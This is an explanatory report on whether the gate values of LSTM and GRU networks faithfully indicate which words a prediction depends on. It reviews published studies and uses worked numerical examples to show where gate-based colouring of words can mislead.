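# Do the gates of a recurrent network show which words matter to it?

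## What is a gate, and what would it mean for one to explain a prediction?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the state, from each element to the next. Engineers have used such networks for machine translation, speech recognition and text classification, and the best-known designs contain gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each word and multiplies by a signal, so a value of 0 blocks the signal and a value of 1 lets all of it through. Gate values are easy to print out, and since 2015 researchers have coloured the words of a sentence by them and presented the result as showing which words are important to the network. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what a gate does in the computation and on the harder question of what "important" means.

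### From words to a state, and from the state to a prediction

The network first converts each word into a vector, $x_t$ for the word at position $t$. In the simplest design, which Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, a Delft master's thesis on how networks learn their gates, takes as the starting point, the state after that word is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the state before the word, $W_x$ and $W_h$ are tables of weights and $b$ is a vector, all learned in training, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are the same at every position, so one network can read sentences of any length. Each entry of the state is a unit. To classify a sentence of $T$ words, say as a good or a bad film review, the network reads to the end and computes

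$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y h_T + b_y)$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier receives the last state and nothing else, so a word can affect the prediction only through whatever trace of it is left in $h_T$.

That trace is fragile because the simple update rewrites the whole state at every later word. The training signal passes back through the same steps and tends to shrink on the way, so the network learns little about distant words. Designers introduced gates to ease this problem, not to explain predictions.

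### The LSTM and the GRU

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, splits the state into two vectors: a cell $c_t$ that stores content, and an exposed part $h_t$ that the rest of the network reads. In the common modern form the computation at each word runs as follows, with $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

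$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \quad \text{(cell)}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

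The fifth line matters most for what follows. The candidate is the new content that could be added to the cell at this word. The input gate scales how much of it goes in, and the forget gate scales how much of the old cell stays, so a high forget gate keeps more, despite its name. Suppose a single unit's cell holds 0.8, its forget gate is 0.9, its candidate is −0.5 and its input gate is 0.2. The new cell value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62. If the input gate were 0.9 instead, the new value would be 0.27.

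The first LSTM had only input and output gates, according to the history of the design in *LSTM* (2015). The forget gate was added later so that the network could reset its own state.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler unit, now known as the gated recurrent unit (GRU), with one state vector and two gates:

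$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \quad \text{(update gate)}$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \quad \text{(reset gate)}$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The update gate then mixes the old state with the candidate, and in this form, which Fan also uses, a high update gate value keeps more of the old state. Some papers use the reverse convention. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), which shares three authors with the original GRU paper and came out the same year, swaps the two terms, so a high value writes more of the candidate. In the rest of this report, a high value means keeping the old state, so values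 from papers with the reverse convention have to be subtracted from 1 before comparison.

An LSTM unit sets its input and forget gates independently, so it can keep all its old content and add the new word, or clear the old content and write nothing. A GRU unit, as Chung and colleagues point out, controls both with a single number, so it cannot write new content without giving up old content in the same proportion. A low update gate at some word may therefore mean that the word is useful, or only that what came before it is not.

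In both designs the gates depend on the current word and the previous state, so the same word can get different gate values in different sentences. A network that reads from left to right sets the gate values for a word before it reads any later words.

### Three kinds of gate

LSTM and GRU gates are vectors, with one value per unit. A network with 150 units produces 150 input-gate values at every word.

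Raiman and Sidor (2015), in *Occam's Gates*, added to the LSTM a gate of another kind, a single number per word that multiplies the entire word vector before the rest of the computation begins:

$$g_t = \sigma(p \cdot x_t + q \cdot h_{t-1} + b), \qquad x'_t = g_t\, x_t$$

The ordinary LSTM equations then run on $x'_t$ in place of $x_t$, with their own gates still in them. The idea relies on Raiman and Sidor's explicit assumption that a word is an inseparable piece of information, to be used whole or not at all. They also added the sum of all gate values to the quantity that training minimises, which penalises open gates, so the network opens few of them. The gate values can be shown directly on the text, and they displayed them as yellow highlighting. Even when $g_t$ is 0 and the word's vector drops out of the equations, the state still changes, because the candidate still contains a term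 from the previous state.

A skip gate does stop it. Campos, Jou and colleagues (2017), in *Skip RNN*, let a yes-or-no value $u_t$ choose between updating the state and copying it:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} S(s_{t-1}, x_t) & \text{if } u_t = 1 \\ s_{t-1} & \text{if } u_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

$S$ stands for any recurrent update, such as an LSTM's or a GRU's. The network applies the update when $u_t$ is 1 and keeps the old state when $u_t$ is 0. It obtains $u_t$ by rounding a running score. After each update, the network computes an increment between 0 and 1 from its state and resets the score to that increment. Each skipped word adds the same increment again until the score reaches 0.5. With an increment of 0.2, the score goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, so the network skips two words and reads the third. Campos and colleagues note that one can therefore compute the number of skipped steps ahead of time, which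 saves computation. But this also makes it hard to interpret the skips as judgements about words, because the network determines which words to skip without using any information from those words.

### From 150 values to one colour

Only a vector gate has to be reduced to one number per word before it can be shown as one colour per word. The cautious option is to plot every unit instead. Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, drew their input gates as a grid with a column for each word and a row for each of the 32 units. Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, drew 150 rows. Grids of that size are hard to read, so researchers usually average over the units, as Wang and Jiang did to compare whole classes of words.

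An average gate value of 0.5 can mean that every unit is half open, or that half are wide open and the other half are shut. The average also counts every unit equally, whereas the output layer gives some units larger weights than others. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) counts how often each gate of a trained LSTM is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and reports several forget gates that are above 0.9 almost all the time. Such a gate adds a constant to the average and carries no information about any particular word.

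Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, give the clearest case of how much an average over units can lose. They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that predicts the next word of a text, and tested whether it preferred the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. They then disabled the 1,300 units one at a time, and two stood out. Disabling one of them reduced accuracy on sentences of this pattern from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. The other played the same role for singular subjects. The gates of these two units behave much as textbooks describe. The input gate opens at a subject of the number that unit tracks and closes at the noun in between, while the forget gate holds the stored value until the verb.

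Both units sit in the second layer. If the input gate of one of them swings from fully closed to fully open, the average over that layer's 650 units moves by about 0.0015, which is too little to see on a colour scale. So the subject noun can be decisive for the verb, through a gate that opens exactly there, and still look like any other word in the averaged picture. This is an extreme example. Lakretz and colleagues found that when subject and verb are close together, many units carry information about grammatical number, and losing any single unit does little harm. The averaged picture doesn't show which of these two cases applies.

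### Three claims in one picture

Gates might be read as a measure of a word's importance because the input gate controls how much of the word's content enters the cell. If the gate is near 0 in every unit, the word adds almost nothing. Training rewards good predictions, so one would expect it to produce gates that open at useful words and close at useless ones.

Palangi and colleagues interpreted their own network this way. They had trained it on a search engine's click logs to match queries with web page titles. For the title "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation", most input gates had very small values at "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation", and they concluded that the gates reduce the effect of these words on the final representation. Their network suits the argument better than most because they had removed the forget gate, so the cell is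 a running sum and nothing written into it fades later.

In the same paper, Palangi and colleagues also took the ten units most active at the end of the sentence and counted how many changed markedly at each word. They labelled a word a keyword if more than four units did so in each direction, reading from the left and from the right. In the counts they print for this title, only "discount" qualifies, with five units in one direction and seven in the other, even though the gates mark it as unimportant. The counts come from a version of the network that reads in both directions, so they may not describe the same trained weights as the gate result.

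A coloured sentence can be read as making any of three claims, which papers easily confuse. The plausibility claim is that the gate is open at words people find important. The dependence claim is that it is open at words the prediction depends on. The ranking claim, which is the strongest, is that the size of the gate orders the words by how much the prediction depends on them, so that a word at 0.8 matters more than a word at 0.4. Wang and Jiang found higher input gates at nouns and verbs than at articles and prepositions, and judged that this makes sense because content words generally matter more to the answer. That is evidence for the plausibility claim. It would support the dependence claim only if the network relied on the same words a person would, which is what one hoped to learn from the gates.

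Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give terms for this difference in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A coloured sentence is therefore faithful if the marked words are the ones the prediction depended on. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions with them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

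The test has to come from the model, and the obvious one is to change the input and watch the output. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to its predicted class $y$ for the sentence $x$, the importance of word $k$ is

$$I_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without word } k)$$

This is a family of definitions more than a single one. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings 26 explanation methods under one scheme and traces their differences to three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the effect. For a sentence one might delete the word or put a blank in its place, measure the probability or the error, and remove words singly or in groups. The results need not agree, so a statement that gates track importance is incomplete until it names the definition. (The measures that researchers have built on such erasure need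 a discussion of their own.)

The ranking claim also requires words to contribute independently of one another, since only then does one number per word make sense as a full account of a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind all heat-map-style explanations and do not endorse it. In "not bad", for example, neither word has a fixed share of the prediction.

Gates have to pass these tests too, even though they are part of the computation and not a score calculated afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg hold any model advertised as inherently interpretable to the same standard. They point to attention weights, which are also numbers inside the network and which researchers took as explanations until experiments cast doubt on them. They are just as critical of declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample, since any explanation simplifies and counterexamples will always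 turn up. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a given region of inputs. On that view, a gate that ranks words well in short film reviews could be worth reading for those reviews but not for other text.

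## At which words do trained gates open?

Most of the evidence that gates mark important words comes from researchers who trained a network, printed its gate values for some text and compared them with their own sense of which words matter. Networks differ in what makes their gates open or close during training, and this affects how much we can infer about a word's importance from a gate opening at it.

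### Gates under a penalty

Nothing in the training of an ordinary LSTM forces the gate shut at a useless word. As long as the word does no harm, a half-open gate costs nothing. The penalty that Raiman and Sidor put on their word gates changes this, because training then minimises

$$J^* = J + \lambda \sum_t g_t$$

where $J$ is the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the price of an open gate. With $\lambda = 0.1$, raising a gate from 0.2 to 0.7 adds 0.05 to the total, so the change pays only if it lowers the prediction error by more than 0.05. This gives a better reason to read the gates as importance than an ordinary LSTM offers. It holds only on average, however. The same few weights compute the gate for every word in every sentence, so a gate can open at a word that usually helps in a sentence where it doesn't. The network can also get round the penalty by pairing small gates with large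 word vectors.

If the penalty is heavy at the start of training, a network can easily satisfy it by closing every gate, which is useless. Raiman and Sidor therefore tried raising $\lambda$ gradually, either linearly or quadratically, until it reached its maximum at a chosen point in training. They report that the penalty improved sentiment classification by 5%, on 11,855 sentences from film reviews, and recall in paraphrase detection by 18%. Raising $\lambda$ linearly did better than keeping it constant, by 1% and 7% on the same tasks. Closing gates evidently helped these networks with new text, so some of what the gates shut out was probably noise.

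Raiman and Sidor relied mainly on bAbI for the highlighting. bAbI is a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks from Facebook. Each story is a list of short statements, called facts, followed by a question, and the facts needed for the answer are labeled. One LSTM reads the words of each fact through word gates and turns the fact into a vector. A second LSTM reads these vectors through fact gates, which also receive the question. Raiman and Sidor showed one story at three points in training. When the network answered 20% of the validation questions correctly, its gates did not separate useful text from useless text. At 60%, the fact gates selected the relevant facts, and at 100%, the word gates were open at words that give a location.

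Raiman and Sidor trained the fact gates towards 1 for every supporting fact and towards 0 for every other fact. The gates' match with the supporting facts therefore confirms that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the network learned which facts matter without this supervision.

The word gates are the more interesting result because they had no such labels, only the penalty. But they seem to have needed the fact labels as well. On the task with one supporting fact, accuracy was 81% without any penalty, 45% with the word penalty alone, 100% with the fact labels alone and 99% with both. A network that answers everything correctly, like the one in the last picture, very probably had the labels. Over all 20 tasks, the word penalty alone lowered accuracy on 11 and raised it on 7. Labelled fact gates were not enough to produce right answers either. On the task with two supporting facts,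 accuracy was 30% with the labels and 32% without any penalty.

Raiman and Sidor also trained a paraphrase detector that reads single characters, with one gate per character. They highlighted two pairs of short informal messages about sport. In one pair, the gates seem to follow the boundaries between words. In the other, they are open at capital letters and closed along the repeated letters of a long "Hmmm". Capitals often begin names, and two messages about the same player are more likely to be paraphrases, which could explain the pattern. But few people would have predicted it, and an explanation found after seeing the pattern is weak evidence that the network worked that way.

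### Stop words, content words and "not"

Wang and Jiang give averages over many words, from gates that had neither a penalty nor labels. Their network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Its central part, the match-LSTM, goes through the hypothesis word by word. At each word it receives the state of a separate LSTM that has read the hypothesis so far, and a blend of the premise's states weighted towards the premise words that best fit the current word. They trained the network on 549,367 sentence pairs and plotted the gates of the 150-unit version, which labelled 85.7% of the test pairs correctly.

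The mean input gate was 0.287 for stop words, such as articles and prepositions, with a standard deviation of 0.084. For content words it was 0.347, with a standard deviation of 0.116. The difference of 0.060 is smaller than either standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the standard deviations describe the spread from word to word, and if both groups are roughly normal, the chance that a random content word has a higher gate than a random stop word is

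$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.347 - 0.287}{\sqrt{0.116^2 + 0.084^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.42) \approx 0.66$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A coin would be right one time in two, and the gate is right about two times in three. The averages are real evidence about the two classes of words. They are poor support for reading a single coloured sentence, where a third of such comparisons would come out the wrong way round.

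The word "not" has a mean input gate of 0.444, with a standard deviation of 0.104. By the same calculation, its gate value is higher than a random stop word's 88% of the time and a random content word's 73% of the time. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because stop-word lists usually group "not" with "the" and "of", while a "not" in the hypothesis can reverse the answer. A network that closed its gates at every stop word would also have closed them at "not". But "not" is much rarer than "the", so we can't tell from the averages whether the gates open at useful words or uncommon ones.

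A word can still affect the prediction when its gate in the match-LSTM is low. The gate multiplies a candidate built from the comparison with the premise, so a low gate at "the" means that little of the comparison made at "the" enters the cell. The word itself has already passed through the other LSTM, whose state goes into the comparisons at all later words.

In an example from Wang and Jiang, the premise describes a dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow, and the hypothesis describes a cat washing its face and whiskers with its front paw. The forget gates are high from the word after "washes" until the end of the hypothesis, so colouring the words by forget gate would highlight "face", "whiskers" and "front paw" rather than "cat". Wang and Jiang think that the network has detected the mismatch between "cat" and "dog", and between "washes" and "jumping", and is keeping it for the final decision.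 If they are right, the importance of "cat" appears in the gates of the words that follow it.

Over the whole test set, the mean forget gate was 0.446 for entailments (pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise), 0.507 for neutral pairs and 0.536 for contradictions. That order fits Wang and Jiang's account, in which the network stores mismatches and outputs "entailment" if it has stored none. But the standard deviations range from 0.123 to 0.170, so a random contradiction has a higher mean than a random entailment only about two times in three, the same as for the input gates. Wang and Jiang rightly present their account as a hypothesis.

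### Gates pushed towards 0 and 1

When gates average around 0.3, it is hard to say whether the network has let a word in or kept it out. Li, He and colleagues treated this as a defect of ordinary training in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018). They ran 10,000 sentence pairs through an LSTM that translates German into English and recorded each input and forget gate in the first layer of its decoder, which produces the English sentence. The values were spread over the whole range without clustering at either end, and many were near 0.5.

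They wanted gates that are clearly open or clearly shut. An ordinary gate is $\sigma(\alpha)$ for some score $\alpha$, and the obvious remedy is to divide $\alpha$ by a small number before applying the sigmoid, which makes the curve steeper. But this amounts to starting with larger weights, and training is free to shrink them again. Li and colleagues used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the score during training:

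$$G(\alpha, \tau) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha + \log U - \log(1-U)}{\tau}\right)$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each gate at each word, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Li and colleagues set to 0.9. A gate with a score of 0 would ordinarily have the value 0.5, but it becomes 0.18 if $U$ is 0.2 and 0.82 if $U$ is 0.8. For the same two draws, a gate with a score of 5, ordinarily 0.993, moves only between 0.982 and 0.999. The noise therefore makes the computation erratic when gates are in the middle of the range, but it barely changes gates near the ends. Where a gate's value matters to the prediction, training can reduce the error by moving the gate's score far from 0, in whichever direction helps. Li and colleagues did not apply this method to the output gates, because forcing those to the extremes too made the results worse.

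The cruder gates slightly improved results on all three tasks. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 31.00 to 31.95 on German to English and from 21.89 to 22.43 on English to German. On next-word prediction, perplexity fell from 57.3 to 56.1. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from at each step, so lower is better. The steeper sigmoid did worse than ordinary training on all three tasks.

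The new gates did not mark important words in the way that the usual reading of the input gate would suggest. The input gates ended up close to 1 for nearly every word, so they barely distinguish one word from another. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network keeps most of the information from every word, and they looked for meaning in the forget gates, which took values near both 0 and 1. In the sentences they plotted, the lowest average forget gates fell mostly at conjunctions, punctuation and clause boundaries, where the network apparently discards old content. A low forget gate at a comma therefore concerns the words before the comma and has little to do with how much the comma itself matters.

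They also noticed that the ordinary LSTM's input gates averaged below 0.5 at some meaningful words, including "wrong", and concluded that the network translated badly because it had failed to take these words in. They did not test this, for instance by opening the gate at "wrong" and looking at the translation. A gate of 0.4 still writes 40% of the candidate, and a network that translates nearly as well as the improved one cannot be losing many meaningful words. Their reasoning also means that no gate value could count against the idea that gates show importance, because they treat a high gate at a meaningful word as evidence that the gates work and a low one as evidence that the network is faulty.

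The two networks have the same architecture, learned from the same sentences and translate about equally well, yet the input gates of one vary from word to word, while those of the other are open almost everywhere. The words that a good translation depends on cannot differ that much between the two networks. So the input gates reflect the training method at least as much as the demands of the task.

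*Quantization Loss Re-Learning Method* (Li, 2019), by a different researcher who wanted LSTMs to run on simpler hardware, gives a reason to be cautious about treating such gates as yes-or-no decisions. On a task of finding names in German text, gates trained with the same noise gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.791, against 0.788 for the ordinary network. Li then rounded the trained network's gates to 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score fell to 0.358. If the gates had already been almost binary, rounding should have changed little. When Li applied the rounding throughout training instead, the score was 0.781, because the other weights had learned to compensate. A network can evidently do the task almost as well with coarse gates, but small differences in gate values matter if it has learned to use them.

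### Comparison with human readers

All of these judgements rest on the researchers' own idea of what a sensible gate would do. Eye-tracking offers a less subjective standard. Readers skip about 40% of the words in a text, without apparent loss of understanding, and look directly at (fixate) the rest. Hahn and Keller (2016), in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*, built a network that also skips words and checked whether it skips the same words that people do.

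Hahn and Keller's network, NEAT, has to read 50 words and then reproduce them. Before each word, an attention module computes a probability, and a random draw then sets a value of 1 or 0. If the value is 1, an LSTM receives the word. If it is 0, the LSTM receives a placeholder that carries no information about the word, but it still updates its state. This resembles Raiman and Sidor's word gate, except that the gate is either open or closed. The module's inputs are the word itself, the state so far and how predictable the word was. Hahn and Keller justify including the word itself by noting that people can often identify the next word out of the corner of the eye before deciding to skip it.

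They first trained the LSTMs on text with randomly chosen gaps, then froze them. Next they trained the attention module by trial and error to show the LSTMs as few words as possible while keeping reconstruction and next-word prediction accurate, with a fixed penalty for each word shown. The training text was about 200 million words of newspaper articles, with no eye-movement data. They tested the model on the Dundee corpus, which records the eye movements of ten people reading 20 newspaper texts. NEAT's attention module showed the LSTMs 60.4% of the words, and the people fixated 61.3%. The table gives the percentage of words for which each method correctly predicted whether a person would fixate or skip the word.

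| Method of predicting fixations and skips | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice at the human rate | 52.6 |
| NEAT | 63.7 |
| Surprisal (how unexpected the word is, given all earlier words) | 64.1 |
| Word frequency | 67.9 |
| Word length | 68.4 |
| Another human reader | 69.5 |
| Best earlier model trained on eye movements | 69.9 |

In predicting which words people fixate, NEAT gets about two thirds of the way from chance to the agreement between one person and another, a respectable result for a network trained without eye-movement data. But a rule that predicts fixations on long words and skips on short ones, with the cutoff set to match the human fixation rate, gets more than nine tenths of the way.

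NEAT looks better on averages by part of speech. It fixates 69.8% of nouns and 44.8% of determiners such as "the", while people fixate 80.3% and 45.2%. The frequency rule puts the parts of speech in much the same order but exaggerates the contrast, with 98.7% for nouns and 22.9% for determiners. People are also less likely to fixate a word if they have just fixated the one before it. NEAT reproduces this better than the frequency rule, which is based on single words. The probability drops to 0.85 of its usual value in people, 0.81 in NEAT and 0.91 under the frequency rule. However, NEAT's choices correlate more strongly with rarity and unpredictability than people's do, and less strongly with word length.

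Which words people look at also depends on what they are reading for. In *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*, a 2017 conference talk that led to a 2023 article in *Cognition*, Hahn and Keller had 20 people read news stories and answer a multiple-choice question about each. The ten who saw the question before the story fixated 34% of the words and answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% and 70% for the other ten. They also slowed down more at words that belonged to the correct answer. A version of NEAT trained to answer questions helped predict how long people looked at each word, beyond what surprisal and word length could explain. So there is no single human ranking of a text's words to check a network's gates against, and the comparison makes sense only if the people and the network have the same task.

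*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* reports that the attention weights of transformers, which have no recurrent state, also predict how long people look at each word when both read to answer a question. Networks with very different mechanisms can apparently learn to favor similar words if the task is the same, so a match with human readers reveals little about a network's mechanism.

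A more basic objection is that human skipping may be a poor standard for judging a network. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.5 million words of eye-tracking data from 104 people. It estimated how well a reader could predict each word from its context and how well the reader could make it out before looking at it. Both strongly affected how long people looked at words, but neither was important for explaining which words they skipped. NEAT's attention module works from the same two things. If people skip words mainly for cruder reasons, such as length, then a network that skips for NEAT's reasons is not human-like even when it skips the same words, and the words people skip are not necessarily ones they found unimportant.

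Hahn and Keller also tested how much the network's output depends on which words it receives. They gave the same frozen LSTMs different selections of words, all of about the same size, and measured how well the network could reproduce the text. The perplexity was 4.5 with NEAT's own selection, 34 with the most informative words by surprisal, 39 with the words that people had actually fixated, and 56 with a random selection. NEAT's selection as a whole therefore mattered to its output, but this result doesn't show that any single word in it did. The human selection would look natural to a person, but the network reproduced the text much worse from it. For a network like NEAT, an explanation that matched human readers more closely would therefore be more plausible but less faithful.

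Raiman and Sidor, Wang and Jiang, and Li and colleagues compared gate values with the words themselves, but not with how the output changes when a word is removed. Their observations support the plausibility claim, though for the match-LSTM they show only a tendency over many words. Gates that only followed word frequency would produce much of the same pattern, even if the prediction did not depend on the words where they open.

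## How much of a word's contribution does its gate value measure?

We can use the LSTM's equations to check how much of a word's contribution its gate value measures, without relying on anyone's judgment of which words matter. We can work out from them how an input gate affects the prediction and what else multiplies the same content before it reaches the prediction.

The cell after word $t$ is $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$. The old cell $c_{t-1}$ follows the same equation one word earlier, so we can substitute it, and keep substituting back to the first word. For three words and a cell that starts at zero, this gives

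$$c_3 = i_3 \odot \tilde{c}_3 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2 + f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1$$

and for a sentence of $T$ words

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} i_t \odot \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The final cell is therefore a weighted sum with one term per word. (Unrolling Mamba, a current recurrent model, gives a sum of the same form.) The classifier then receives $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$. If we ignore the tanh, word $t$ contributes the following to the score of class $y$, where $m$ runs over the units and $w_{y,m}$ is the classifier's weight for unit $m$:

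$$C_t = \sum_m w_{y,m}\; o_{T,m} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_{k,m}\Big)\, i_{t,m}\; \tilde{c}_{t,m}$$

Colouring each word in a sentence by its input gate value shows one of these five factors, averaged over the units. The other four can vary independently of it.

Even when the gate is wide open for a word, later forgetting alone can erase most of what the word wrote. With forget gates of 0.9, 59% is left after five more words and 12% after twenty. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured this fading in an LSTM that predicts the next word, by computing how much a small change in an earlier word's vector changes the cell. On average, much of the effect was gone after about five words, although some remained after more than twenty.

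The candidate matters as much as the gate, because a gate of 1 multiplied by a candidate of 0 adds nothing to the cell. Only the candidate can be negative, so a gate value can't show whether a word is evidence for or against a class. In the translation network that Li and colleagues trained with noisy gates, the input gates were close to 1 at nearly every word, so differences in how much the words contributed must have come mostly from the other factors.

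The output gate at the last step is the same for every word, so it doesn't change how the words rank within one unit. Together with the classifier's weights, it sets how much each unit counts. A word's effect also depends on what other words have contributed to the cell, because the tanh flattens out. Raising a cell from 0 to 1 raises its tanh by 0.76, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.03.

A word's gate value can be a poor measure of its contribution, as an example with invented numbers shows. A network reads the phrase "dull film overall". It has a single unit and no tanh, and its output gate and classifier weight are both 1. A positive score means a good review.

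| Word | Input gate | Later forget gates | Candidate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.9 | −2.0 | −0.648 |
| film | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| overall | 0.5 | none | 0.2 | 0.100 |

The score is −0.467, a bad review, and "dull" makes it negative despite having the lowest gate. Colouring the words by gate value would highlight "film", which contributes least. In an ordinary LSTM, the tanh would keep the candidate value from going below −1, and "dull" would contribute −0.324, still enough to make the total negative.

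### Networks that only compute weighted sums

In an ordinary LSTM, the candidate at each word also depends on the previous state. The term for "overall" may therefore partly reflect "dull", and the sum is over candidates rather than separate words. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested how much the LSTM needs this dependence by removing parts of the network and retraining it. The simplest change replaced the candidate with $W_c x_t$, which depends only on the current input. The table gives their results for next-word prediction, question answering, dependency parsing (scored by the percentage of words attached to the right word with the right label) and English-to-German translation.

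| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Question answering (F1) | Parsing (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 38.2 |
| Candidate from current input only | 80.5 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 37.8 |
| Same, without output gate | 81.6 | 77.9 | 88.3 | 38.4 |
| Candidate and gates from current input only | 83.3 | 77.2 | 88.0 | 37.0 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 66.5 | 84.6 | 26.5 |

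Levy and colleagues reused settings that others had tuned for the full LSTM, so the comparison favours the full LSTM. Even so, using the simpler candidate reduced performance little or not at all, while removing the gates reduced it a great deal. They concluded that the LSTM's success in language tasks comes mainly from the weighted sum that the gates compute.

The experiment shows that a network without gates does badly, but not that a word with a higher gate value matters more, so it doesn't support colouring words by their gates. A word's weight in the sum is the product of its input gate and all later forget gates, and its contribution is that weight multiplied by its candidate.

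The row where the gates depend only on the current input is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of gates. In a one-layer network of that kind, a word has the same input gate in every sentence, so the gate could reflect how useful the word is on average, or how rare it is, but not how much it matters in a particular sentence. But most of the networks in the table have several layers, and the upper layers receive the output of the lower ones, which already includes information from other words.

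Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017), in *Recurrent Additive Networks*, had earlier built a network on the same principle. Its candidate is a linear function of the current input, it has no output gate, and one version also has no tanh. They trained a one-layer network without the tanh on about a billion words of text. It reached a perplexity of 47.2, compared with 47.5 for an LSTM with 50% more parameters. On a much smaller text collection, it did worse than the LSTM, with a perplexity of 85.5 compared with 82.7.

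In the billion-word network, the contributions add up exactly to the scores before the softmax, so one could calculate how much each earlier word contributed to the next word's score by summing over the units. Lee and colleagues used a simpler method. For each position, they drew an arrow to the earlier word with the largest weight in any single unit. A word's weight in a unit is its input gate times the later forget gates. In their four example sentences, the arrows link verbs to their subjects and objects, sometimes over long distances.

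These arrows account for forgetting, unlike a plot of input gates, but they leave out the candidate and the output layer. In "dull film overall", the weights are 0.324, 0.81 and 0.5, so the arrow would go to "film". Taking the maximum over hundreds of units also lets one unit determine the arrow, even if the prediction does not depend on that unit. Four sentences with sensible arrows are evidence for the plausibility claim, but the architecture would have allowed a stricter test.

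### A word that acts through another word's gate

Even a word's complete contribution differs from the effect of removing the word. If we delete "film" from the example, we also remove its forget gate, so "dull" contributes −0.72 instead of −0.648. The score falls from −0.467 to −0.62, a change of 0.153, although "film" contributed only 0.081. Nearly half of the change comes from "dull", which the forget gate had weakened.

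The gap can be much wider. A second illustration uses the phrase "not good" and a network with two units. The classifier reads only the first, with a weight of 1, and adds a bias of −1. The word "not" writes only to the second unit. That unit has no direct influence on the score, but it feeds into the input gate of the first unit at the next word and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1. The candidate of "good" in the first unit is 2. Again leaving out the tanh and the output gate, the scores are

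$$\text{with "not":}\quad 0.1 \times 2 - 1 = -0.8$$
$$\text{without "not":}\quad 0.9 \times 2 - 1 = +0.8$$

Removing "not" reverses the prediction, yet "not" contributes exactly 0 to the weighted sum. "Good" contributes 0.2, and the bias accounts for the rest. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the gate value at "good" as fixed, and "not" affects the prediction only by changing that value.

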